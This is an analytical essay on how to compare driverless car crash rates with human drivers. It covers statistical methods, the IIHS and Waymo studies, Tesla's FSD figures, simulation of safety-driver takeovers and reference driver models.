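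Researchers test the randomness assumption by comparing innocent drivers across different kinds of crash. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* compares innocent drivers in 90,467 two-vehicle crashes with those in 9,295 three-vehicle crashes, on the reasoning that a third vehicle is even more likely to be there by chance. Zhang and colleagues sorted 114,666 crashes in Michigan by the at-fault driver's mistake. Heavy vehicles were about 12% of the innocent parties when the other driver was speeding, but only 4% when the other driver failed to stop in time. Perhaps speeding crashes happen more on roads with many heavy vehicles. An analyst who pools crashes involving different mistakes can get the exposure wrong for any one of them.

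For an ADS, the bigger worry is that its driving style affects how often others hit it. Suppose that per 100 million miles, humans cause 100 recorded crashes and are the innocent party in another 100, while a slow ADS causes 40 and is the innocent party in 25, because many low-speed collisions are too mild to be recorded. The ADS causes 60% fewer crashes per mile, but its ratio of at-fault to innocent crashes is 1.6, compared with 1.0 for humans. This is the collider bias from the French studies. Abrupt braking lowers the ratio. If the ADS causes 100 crashes over the same distance but its braking leads others to hit it 200 times, its ratio is 0.5, although it causes as many crashes per mile as humans.

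*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applies the method to rear-end crashes in the NHTSA reports that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them (ratio 0.121, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers, the ratio is 1. Excluding the dominant operator's crashes gives a similar ratio but widens the interval to 0.00–0.45.

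Jang acknowledges the problem of abrupt braking but finds no sign of it, because the ADS was stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes and human-driven cars were stationary in 65%. That check is weak because a car that brakes sharply and gets hit while still rolling would not count as stationary. Even so, abrupt braking would have to make others hit the ADS about eight times as often to explain the whole difference, which seems unlikely.

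The method also depends on who assigns fault. Zhang and colleagues note that police may be quicker to cite drivers with a suspended licence, even when they did not cause the crash. Dufournet and colleagues recommend hiding the factor under study from the experts who judge responsibility. With an ADS, the operator writes the crash report. Jang had a language model read the narratives in these reports, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the ADS had struck the other party, according to the recorded points of contact. Jang therefore based the ratio on the points of contact.

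### When the subgroups run out of crashes

Even an analyst who has identified the right confounders may not have enough crashes to adjust for them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a checklist for crash studies that includes accounting for geography, road type and operating conditions. Dividing crashes by two kinds of light, three of weather, four of road and three of traffic density already makes 72 groups. The 430 ADS crashes in the day and night table would average about six per group, and many groups would have fewer because crashes cluster in common conditions.

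Suppose one group, busy main roads on rainy nights, has 3 ADS crashes in 1 million miles, and the human rate there is 6 per million. The ADS seems twice as safe. To find the 95% interval, one looks for the average counts that would make a result of 3 surprising, assuming that crashes follow a Poisson distribution:

- If the true average were 0.62, 3 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time.
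- If the true average were 8.77, 3 or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time.

The interval therefore runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes per million miles, so the ADS's crash rate could be a tenth of the human rate or almost 50% above it. If the same rate continued for 3 million miles, the 9 crashes would give an interval from 1.4 to 5.7, with the upper end just below the human rate. A group with no crashes isn't proven safe either, because zero crashes in 1 million miles is compatible with a rate of up to 3.7 per million miles.

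Analysts usually respond by merging groups or fitting a regression model. A simple model assumes that the ratio between the ADS and human rates is the same in every group, so that crashes on dry days help to estimate the risk on wet ones. This narrows the intervals but ignores differences between groups that matter for assigning authority. For example, the model will not show that the ADS is worse on rainy nights if it is better in general.

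Causal diagrams help here by showing which variables one can leave out. One need not split the data by a mediator such as speed when estimating the whole effect, or by a condition that affects crashes but is equally common for both drivers. If one driver has no miles in a group, no statistical method can recover that driver's crash rate there from the data. For example, if the ADS has never driven in snow, the back-door formula lacks an ADS rate for snow, which has to come from an assumption, a simulation or a test drive.

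## Who crashes less under the same driving conditions?

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, and Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough of its driverless mileage to do so. Most of the evidence on how often driverless cars crash is therefore about Waymo.

### An independent count of Waymo's crashes

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Weighting the human rate to match Waymo's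 mix of cities lowers it to 3.84, which would make the difference 67%.

Both rates count vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Comparing the ADS rate with the number of human collisions per mile instead would make the ADS look far worse than it is. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

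Differences in reporting are the harder problem. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while until June 2025 NHTSA required operators of automated vehicles to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues merged 1,692 reports into 977 incidents, then excluded those on private property, those under manual driving, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate arm hitting the car. They still counted a crash as automated if a safety driver took over only for a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre.

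That left 736 incidents from all operators. The three researchers read the operators' narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. At least two had to agree on the answer, and they discussed the incidents where no two did. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups as reportable.

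The result depends heavily on this judgement. Driverless Waymo cars account for 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 incidents per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear "yes" cases would give 0.5, which is 88% below the human rate.

As a check, Teoh and colleagues searched the reports for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. They concluded that their method may overcount ADS crashes. I doubt that this follows, because the "no" cases are so numerous that these percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 crashes that the researchers counted. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymo cars, counting by police involvement would give them about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a rate of 1.7. That rate is still 59%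 below the human rate, and it may be too high, since police may attend minor robotaxi crashes that they would otherwise ignore. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if 139 of the 308 incidents that the researchers rejected were reportable.

### Types of crash

Waymo's advantage is largest in crashes that depend most on the car's own driving. Its cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers did. In two-vehicle crashes, they ran into the vehicle ahead twice, 91% less often per mile than humans did. T-bone and angle crashes were 61% rarer. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but the 95% interval for the ratio of those two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so there may be no real difference.

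Crashes with cyclists were the only type that happened at a higher rate than with human drivers, 1.19 times as high. That figure is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. NHTSA's rules also cover more trivial contacts with cyclists than police records do.

Injury crashes were 81% less common per mile, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Jang estimates this effect using crashes from several operators that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of the ADS crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among ADS cars with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The 68% reduction in all crashes does not have this problem. No one died in a crash with an ADS car during the study, but the human rate predicts only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles.

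### Darkness and slow streets

Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human crashes. They had no mileage by light, so they rightly decline to read these shares as rates. The totals do narrow the possibilities, though. Per million miles driven at any hour, Waymo had 0.52 crashes in the dark and humans had 1.09, so:

Waymo's rate in the dark ÷ human rate in the dark = (0.52 ÷ 1.09) × (human share of miles in the dark ÷ Waymo's share of miles in the dark)

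If Waymo's cars and human drivers drove the same share of their miles in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be 52% lower in the dark and 74% lower in the light. Waymo's rate in the dark would be higher than the human rate only if its share of dark miles were less than about half the human share, which seems unlikely for a taxi service with plenty of evening customers.

The same calculation is less reassuring for slow streets. Streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less had 48% of Waymo's crashes and 8% of human crashes. Waymo therefore had 0.62 slow-street crashes per million miles driven on all the roads in the study, and humans had 0.31. Waymo's cars are safer on slow streets only if the share of their driving done there is more than twice the human share. It may well be in dense city centres, but Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit either. Police also recorded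 no speed limit for 24% of the human crashes.

The 68% figure therefore compares crashes on somewhat different roads. Even with freeways excluded, a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, where Waymo had no crashes. It is unclear which side this favours, because slow city streets have more junctions and pedestrians per mile.

### Waymo's own comparisons

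Researchers at Waymo compare its cars with human drivers by counting outcomes recorded for both, such as injuries and airbag deployments, which avoids having to judge narratives. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% rarer than for human drivers, those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were each 82% rarer, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% rarer.

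By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 predicted. Waymo's cars had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 predicted, which largely removes the doubt left by the three cyclist crashes in the IIHS study.

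Waymo's researchers account for location by dividing the map into cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. They do not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that crash rates are generally higher late at night than in the daytime. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving late at night than humans do, the human benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

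Waymo's researchers make another adjustment that favours Waymo. They raise the human rate of injury crashes because they estimate that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The airbag figures also show an 82% reduction, without any such correction. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so neither underreporting nor empty cars can explain most of the difference.

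The benchmark excludes any crash in which the Waymo car made no contact, because police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else, the crash does not count toward Waymo's rate.

### The same cities with different benchmarks

The table shows both sets of results in crashes per million miles. The results from Teoh and colleagues cover police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's cover injury crashes up to June 2026.

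| City | Waymo (Teoh and colleagues) | Humans | Difference | Waymo (own figures) | Benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| **San Francisco** | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| **Los Angeles** | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| **Austin** | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| **Atlanta** | – | – | – | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
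| **All** | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Austin is the exception in the IIHS study, but Waymo had only 2 crashes there in 555,000 miles. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury crash rate there is now the lowest of its five cities.

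San Francisco is more puzzling because Waymo's advantage there is modest in one study and its largest in the other. Most of the difference comes from the estimates of the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Removing Waymo's correction for underreporting lowers its benchmark to about 4.6, which is still more than three times the estimate by Teoh and colleagues.

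Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of area. The IIHS study used the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco, and dense areas generally have higher crash rates. California's crash records often lacked coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues had to match crashes to the region by place name. Waymo's method suits the question better here, and the true advantage in San Francisco is probably well above 35%. However, Waymo chose that method to study its own cars, and both comparisons rely on its mileage figures.

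Crash rates can differ greatly between companies, so an average across them can mislead. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared two driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers in the same city. Waymo's crash rate over about a million miles was below the human benchmark. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had a rate well above the benchmark over about 750,000 miles.

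### Dawn, dusk and turns

Studies that compare the kinds of crash that occur do not give crash rates, but they can include companies that publish no mileage and show which kinds are unusually common for an ADS. Abdel-Aty and Ding found odds ratios of 1.98 for turning (95% interval 1.42 to 2.78) and 0.34 for rain (0.20 to 0.58), besides the 5.25 for dawn and dusk. They suggest that rapidly changing light may confuse sensors and that turns demand more awareness of other traffic. Both explanations are possible, but the study did not test them.

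The data on automated cars combine different companies and may also include human driving. Abdel-Aty and Ding excluded Level 2 cars from the matched comparison, but they do not report excluding crashes in which a human was driving the ADS car. Such crashes are common in their wider data, where a human was driving in 72% of the 67 rear-end crashes in which an ADS car hit the vehicle ahead. Some of the turns attributed to ADS may therefore have been made by human drivers.

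The reporting thresholds also differ. The human crashes come from police records, whereas California requires ADS operators to report any damage. Teoh and colleagues judged 72% of T-bone crashes serious enough to report to the police, but only 11% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. Unfiltered ADS data will therefore overrepresent the light scrapes that happen easily in slow turns.

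Few crashes happen at dawn or dusk. If their 3.5% share in the wider data also holds in the matched sample, the odds ratio of 5.25 is based on about 19 ADS crashes. The statistical model also adjusts for crash type and injury severity, which partly result from how the car drove. Because the model has separate terms for going straight, backing and entering a lane, the odds ratio for turning compares turns only with the remaining movements. The dawn and dusk result is a good reason to record mileage by lighting condition, but it should not yet determine whether the human or the system drives at those times. The IIHS study cannot test the result because it counts dawn and dusk as light.

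Jang seems to find the opposite about turns. The study compares up to 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes, using a language model to sort the driverless crash narratives by type. Jang repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash and kept only the differences that held under all of them. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and turn-across-path crashes made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share.

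Severe backing crashes looked ten times as common for an automated driving system (ADS) when any tow made a crash count as severe. But operators tow a car that cannot resume automated driving even if it has little damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no ADS backing crashes counted as severe.

The two results on turns do not contradict each other because they count different things. In a turn-across-path crash, either vehicle may be the one that turns, typically left across oncoming traffic. Abdel-Aty and Ding instead count crashes in which the ADS car itself was turning, in any direction and whatever it touched. An invented example shows how both can be right:

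| Out of 100 crashes each (invented numbers) | ADS | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Turning, and crossing another vehicle's path | 3 | 8 |
| Turning, with some other contact | 17 | 3 |
| Going straight when another vehicle turns across | 2 | 7 |
| All other crashes | 78 | 82 |

The ADS was turning in 20 of its 100 crashes and the human in 11 of 100, which gives an odds ratio of (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (11 ÷ 89) = 2.0. Yet turn-across-path crashes make up 5% of the ADS's crashes and 15% of the human's, a ratio of 0.33. The real studies also differ in that Jang excluded supervised driving and minor contacts.

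Jang's result is uncertain because the language model matched the recorded crash type in only 74% of the cases Jang could check, and the federal data offer no direct way to check turn-across-path crashes. Waymo's crash rates support the finding, however. Its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, compared with 82% for all injury crashes, so they became a smaller share of the total. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Waymo's cars account for 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data.

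### Tesla's supervised cars and robotaxis

Tesla publishes collision figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system in which the human and the system drive together. In November 2025 the company claimed that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) examined the North American figures. Teslas using FSD drove 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times Tesla's highway figure of 1.5 million for the average American car.

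The average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks features such as automatic emergency braking. FSD's advantage is smaller against Teslas with active safety features but without FSD, which drove 5 million miles per major collision. Teslas with FSD drove 1.8 times as far per major collision, or had 44% fewer collisions per mile. Autopilot's advantage was almost the same size before Goodall adjusted for road type, which reduced it to 10%. Tesla now separates highways from other roads, which should remove some of that bias, although Koopman finds its definition of a highway unclear.

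Several of his other objections also suggest that even 1.8 is too favourable:

- Drivers probably use FSD on easier miles. It reportedly switches off in sun glare, for instance, when humans also struggle to see.
- Tesla uses the same five-second cut-off as it did for Autopilot. NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds, and a surprised driver may need more than five to respond.
- The most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

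By Tesla's own figures, Teslas built before 2014, which lack the newer safety features, drove 776,000 miles per major collision on roads other than highways, compared with 505,000 for the average car. Automation can't explain the difference. These Teslas may have more careful drivers or be driven on easier roads, or Tesla may miss some of their crashes. Any of these biases could also make FSD look safer than it is.

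One of Koopman's arguments is weaker. He contrasts Tesla's finding that major collisions are about three times as common off the highway with federal figures showing more deaths per mile on rural roads. But collisions and deaths can follow different patterns, and rural roads are not the same as highways. He still seems right overall that Tesla's report cannot show whether switching FSD on makes a trip safer or more dangerous.

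Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene, so even a very low crash rate would not show how the software drives alone. Tesla also withholds from the public details of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, and does not publish the driverless mileage needed for a comparison with Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for its study, notes that only Waymo provides such mileage voluntarily.

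A safety driver may hide how often an ADS would hit something on its own. In the IIHS data, the ADS car was the striking vehicle in 1 of 41 police-reportable crashes with a driver in the vehicle and no remote operator. Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel were the striking vehicle in 11 of 64. Perhaps safety drivers brake in time to prevent most crashes in which the ADS would have hit something, so the crashes that remain are mainly those in which others hit the ADS car. The evidence is thin, though, because the supervised cars belonged to several companies, and including 12 crashes with both a driver and a remote operator raises the supervised figure to 4 of 53.

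### Which human is the benchmark?

The IIHS and Waymo comparisons use the average local driver as their human benchmark, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right benchmark for deciding whether to replace today's traffic with robotaxis, but it is less useful for judging whether an ADS drives better than a sober person who is watching the road. Waymo has defined an attentive driver for its simulations but cannot calculate a crash rate for one, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

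Some benchmarks cover a narrower group of human drivers. Chen and Shladover used ride-hail drivers, who do similar work in the same city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which compared Waymo with all drivers and with drivers of recent cars that had modern driver assistance. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the recent cars. Old cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage, but the recent-car group may still include drunk or distracted drivers.

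The IIHS figures allow a rough comparison between an attentive driver and Waymo. They show 0.54 single-vehicle crashes per million miles, 2.82 two-vehicle involvements and 0.63 involvements with three or more vehicles. If every crash has exactly one driver at fault, a human who never caused a crash but was hit by others as often as anyone else would avoid all of the first group, half of the second and about a third of the third. About 1.8 crashes per million miles would remain, which is more than Waymo's 1.28 and slightly more than the 1.7 from the stricter count based on police involvement.

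Waymo's cars may compare well even with a very careful human driver. But a real attentive driver would also avoid some crashes that other people's mistakes would cause, and the uncertainty about road types applies here too. The comparison is of little use for judging overrides, because someone who takes over from an ADS may have been looking elsewhere a few seconds earlier, whereas the careful driver has been driving all along.

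The table below summarizes the evidence for each condition. The human benchmark is the average local driver, and the driverless cars are Waymo's unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | Who crashes less per mile? | How firm is this? |
|---|---|---|
| **Light: day** | Waymo | Fairly firm, although there is no mileage by light |
| **Light: dark** | Probably Waymo | Moderate. Humans do better only if Waymo's share of dark miles is less than about half of theirs |
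| **Light: dawn and dusk** | Unknown | The 5.25 is not a crash rate and probably rests on few crashes |
| **Road: city streets overall** | Waymo | Firm. Two methods give 68% and 82% |
| **Road: limits of 25 mph or less** | Unclear | Depends on unpublished mileage |
| **Road: freeways** | Unknown | Both comparisons leave freeways out, and Tesla's figures are for supervised driving |
| **Manoeuvre: crossing paths at intersections** | Waymo | Firm. 15 injury crashes, against 404 predicted |
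| **Manoeuvre: following another vehicle** | Waymo | Fairly firm. Only 2 crashes, but the whole interval favours Waymo |
| **Manoeuvre: the car itself turning** | Unknown | The 1.98 has no mileage behind it and may include human driving |
| **City: Phoenix and Los Angeles** | Waymo | Firm. Both studies find reductions of 65% to 76% |
| **City: San Francisco** | Waymo | Firm on direction but not on size (35% or 90%). Cruise did worse than human ride-hail drivers |
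| **City: Austin** | Waymo | Fairly firm since the mileage grew, but only on Waymo's own figures |
| **City: Atlanta** | Waymo | Moderate. Waymo's own figures, over 8.6 million miles |

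## How can one tell whose decision was better in a single crash?

To judge whether a particular driver was right to take the wheel, an investigator has to reconstruct what would have happened if the driver had left the system alone. The investigator cannot determine this from crash rates.

Engineers can rerun the software to see what the system would have done in the human's place. Because they can't rerun a person, researchers estimate what a human would have done in the system's place using a reference driver model, which defines how a competent human would respond.

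### Running the software again

Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo worked out what would have happened in 2019 if the trained operators in its test cars had not disengaged the system:

1. Engineers start the software in a simulator with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of disengagement, and feed it the recorded sensor data. The software then drives the simulated car for a few seconds.
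2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, they count no contact.
3. If it does, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with a modelled reaction and compare the paths again.
4. If the two still touch, they grade the severity of the contact by what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep up speed. The car behind doesn't need to slow, so it doesn't. In the simulator, the Waymo car does slow, and the recorded car behind would drive through it. A real driver would have braked, so the engineers have a model of a human driver brake the car behind.

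There were 47 contacts in total, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Of the simulated contacts, 27 happened only in the simulator. (These were less than 0.1% of disengagements, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in the 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 230 miles or so.) In the other two, the operator took over and the car made contact anyway, but the simulation suggested that the crash would have been moderately worse without the takeover. If the simulations are right, both takeovers helped.

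Schwall and colleagues expected no injury in 30 of the 47 contacts. The other 17 carried at least a 10% chance of a minor injury, and eight of those were violent enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. Five of the eight happened only in the simulator.

An override was most clearly needed in four cases where another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing and signalling for a right turn. The operators took over, whereas the simulated software turned and made contact. In a fifth case, the outcome may have depended on an assumption about the other driver, who came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late one night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph because Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If they had modelled an alert driver, the cars might not have collided.

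### What the method leaves open

Waymo ran each simulation with the software version that was in the car at the time. Better results from the newest version would have proved little, because its developers had already learned from these same disengagements. The drawback is that the results describe the software of 2019.

The model also gave each road user only one possible response to a given situation, although real response times vary between people and from moment to moment. Schwall and colleagues chose this for transparency and simplicity, but it can distort the count of contacts. Suppose the driver behind had a 10% chance of hitting the Waymo car in each of 100 disengagements (these numbers are invented). One should expect about ten contacts, but a simulated driver with typical responses would brake in time in all 100, so the model would count none. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning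 probabilities to the outcomes as a possible improvement.

The second step is also weak because the engineers model other people's reactions only if the paths overlap. If another driver swerved because of something the operator did, the swerve stays in the recording, and the simulated car may pass through a gap that the swerve created. That would make an override look unnecessary when it was needed.

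The operators' performance is a poor guide to how ordinary drivers would do. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them, and monitored them for drowsiness. The operators also decided when to take over, so their cases are not a random sample of emergencies.

### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself west along El Camino Real in Mountain View at about 21 mph, in the middle of three lanes. The weather was clear and the road was dry. According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, filed with the state, a car in the left lane began moving into the minivan's lane to avoid a box truck that was blocking two lanes. The test driver took over and steered right, and the minivan's right rear corner hit a motorcycle that was overtaking at about 28 mph. The motorcyclist was taken to hospital, and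 the minivan's bumper had minor damage.

Waymo gave two somewhat different accounts of why the driver took over. In the state report, it wrote that he did so "out of an abundance of caution", and in its blog post, that he was reacting quickly to what he thought would be a collision. The difference affects how to judge him, because a driver who only wants extra room has time to check the right lane first, but one who expects an impact within a second may not.

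Waymo also claimed that its software would have avoided the crash. The software was tracking both the car and the motorcycle, and in the company's simulation it slowed down and moved slightly within its lane. Waymo runs such a simulation after every disengagement, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article carried by Government Technology, so this one was routine. But the crash came days before California allowed Waymo to test cars with no driver, and the company had an obvious interest in the result.

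The claim is plausible. The driver hit the motorcyclist by moving into the right lane, so software that stayed in the middle lane would have avoided that particular collision almost automatically. The harder part is showing that it would not have had a different one, either with the merging car or with the motorcycle. Waymo published no data from the simulation, and an outsider would need several things to check it:

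- **The recording of the last few seconds.** The motorcyclist had been behind the minivan and was gaining on it by about 3 metres per second. If the motorcycle was still partly behind the minivan when the driver took over, a minivan that slowed down might have been hit from the rear.
- **The smallest gap in the simulation.** A nudge away from the car on the left would presumably have been a nudge toward the motorcycle on the right. Missing it by a metre and a half would be reassuring, and missing it by ten centimetres would not.
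- **The assumed reactions.** The result should survive if the merging driver notices the minivan half a second later, or doesn't notice it at all.
- **The software version.** Waymo's post does not identify it, and a later version would not show what the car would have done that morning.
- **The position of the truck.** Waymo did not specify which two lanes it was blocking. If the middle lane was one of them, the software would soon have had to stop or change lanes too.

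The simulator also needs to be tested. One good way would be to start it at random moments in drives where nobody intervened, let the software continue from there, and compare the predicted path with the one the car took. Ideally, someone other than Waymo would run this test.

### A tenth of a second

A simple calculation shows how easily such a verdict can change. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

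stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

With a response time of 0.5 seconds, this is 7.5 + 16.1 = 23.6 metres, so the car stops in time. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, the car has used up 22.5 metres before it starts to brake, leaving 7.5. Its speed at impact is then:

√(15² − 2 × 7 × 7.5) = √120 ≈ 11 m/s

The cutoff is a response time of (30 − 16.1) ÷ 15 = 0.93 seconds, in which the car travels the whole distance not needed for braking.

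| Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Stops 6.4 m short |
| 0.8 s | Stops 1.9 m short |
| 0.93 s | Just stops |
| 1.0 s | Hits at 3.9 m/s |
| 1.2 s | Hits at 7.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | Hits at 11 m/s |
| 2.0 s | Hits at 15 m/s, without braking |

Braking slightly too late leads to a surprisingly fast impact. A driver who starts braking 0.07 seconds after the last moment when the car could still stop in time hits the obstacle at 14 km/h, because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance while it is still going fast.

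Suppose a driver took over from the automated system and swerved into a ditch. If the system reliably responds within 0.5 seconds, it would have stopped the car in time, and the override was unnecessary. This conclusion is fairly robust, since it fails only if the road was too slippery for the car to brake at 5 m/s².

It is harder to say whether an attentive human would have stopped, since people's response times vary. In an invented example, half of attentive drivers respond within 0.8 seconds and about two thirds take between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. The times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail of slow responses than of fast ones. About 69% of these drivers would stop in time and the other 31% would hit the obstacle. If a simulation gave every driver the typical response time of 0.8 seconds, all of them would avoid the crash.

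The percentages are also sensitive to the assumed response time and braking delay. If the typical response took 1.0 seconds instead of 0.8, only 40% of drivers would stop. If it stayed at 0.8 but the brakes took a quarter of a second to reach full force, the dividing line would fall to about 0.81 seconds and roughly half would stop. An analyst who reports a single outcome for the human should therefore say how far the assumed response time is from the dividing line.

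In some crashes, no better decision was available. In the example, braking cannot prevent a collision once the obstacle is less than 16.1 metres away. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) uses the robotics term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every possible path ends in a collision. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving software reacts to sudden hazards, has a criterion that covers only braking. It counts a collision as unavoidable if constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the original path could not prevent it. With the shortest warning, half a second, this applied to 22% of the scenes in one of its two data sets and 28% in the other. Swerving might have prevented some of these collisions. If nothing could have prevented a collision, any mistake must have been made earlier.

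### Reference drivers

When a driverless car crashes, there is no human decision to compare with the system's, so the comparison has to use a reference driver's. UNECE Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, uses a modelled competent and careful driver with a fixed response time to help specify how well a system must perform.

Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues object to fixed response times in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They argue that response time in real traffic depends heavily on the situation. People respond sooner to a car that quickly grows larger in the windscreen than to one that drifts gradually into their lane. It is also often unclear when to start measuring the response time.

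Waymo's alternative is a model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The analysis starts with what a driver would expect, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning left. An analyst marks when the first surprising sign appears and when the evidence is complete. The model's response time increases with the interval between them, following a line fitted to data from real crashes and near-crashes. The simulated driver then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just over a quarter of a second, and can swerve at the same time.

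NIEON is demanding in one respect, because no real person is always attentive. But people still have to choose the two moments that determine the response time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark for its software and adjusts how strict that mark is by selecting the response time. In the braking example, a reference driver who responds in 0.9 seconds avoids the crash and one who responds in 1.0 seconds does not, so a system that crashed would fail against the first driver but could pass against the second.

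### Replaying fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues tested both Waymo's software and NIEON on real fatal crashes. They requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. The researchers then excluded heavy trucks, motorcycles and other road users that the software could not replace, as well as roads where Waymo's service did not operate, which left 72 crashes.

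Waymo's researchers then put the software in place of one of the people involved. In 52 simulations, it replaced the initiator, whose surprising action started the conflict. In 39, it replaced the responder, who had to deal with that action.

| Role of the software | Simulations | Avoided without urgent action | Avoided by hard braking or steering | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Initiator** | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
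| **Responder** | 39 | 20 | 12 | 7 |

In three of the seven collisions, another vehicle rear-ended the simulated car, and nothing the software did would have helped.

The perfect score for initiators mostly shows that software which obeys traffic lights, gives way and stays in its lane does not repeat the errors that started these crashes. This is a real benefit, but replaying human crashes tests the software only in conflicts that humans got into, so it cannot reveal any kind of crash that the software causes but humans don't.

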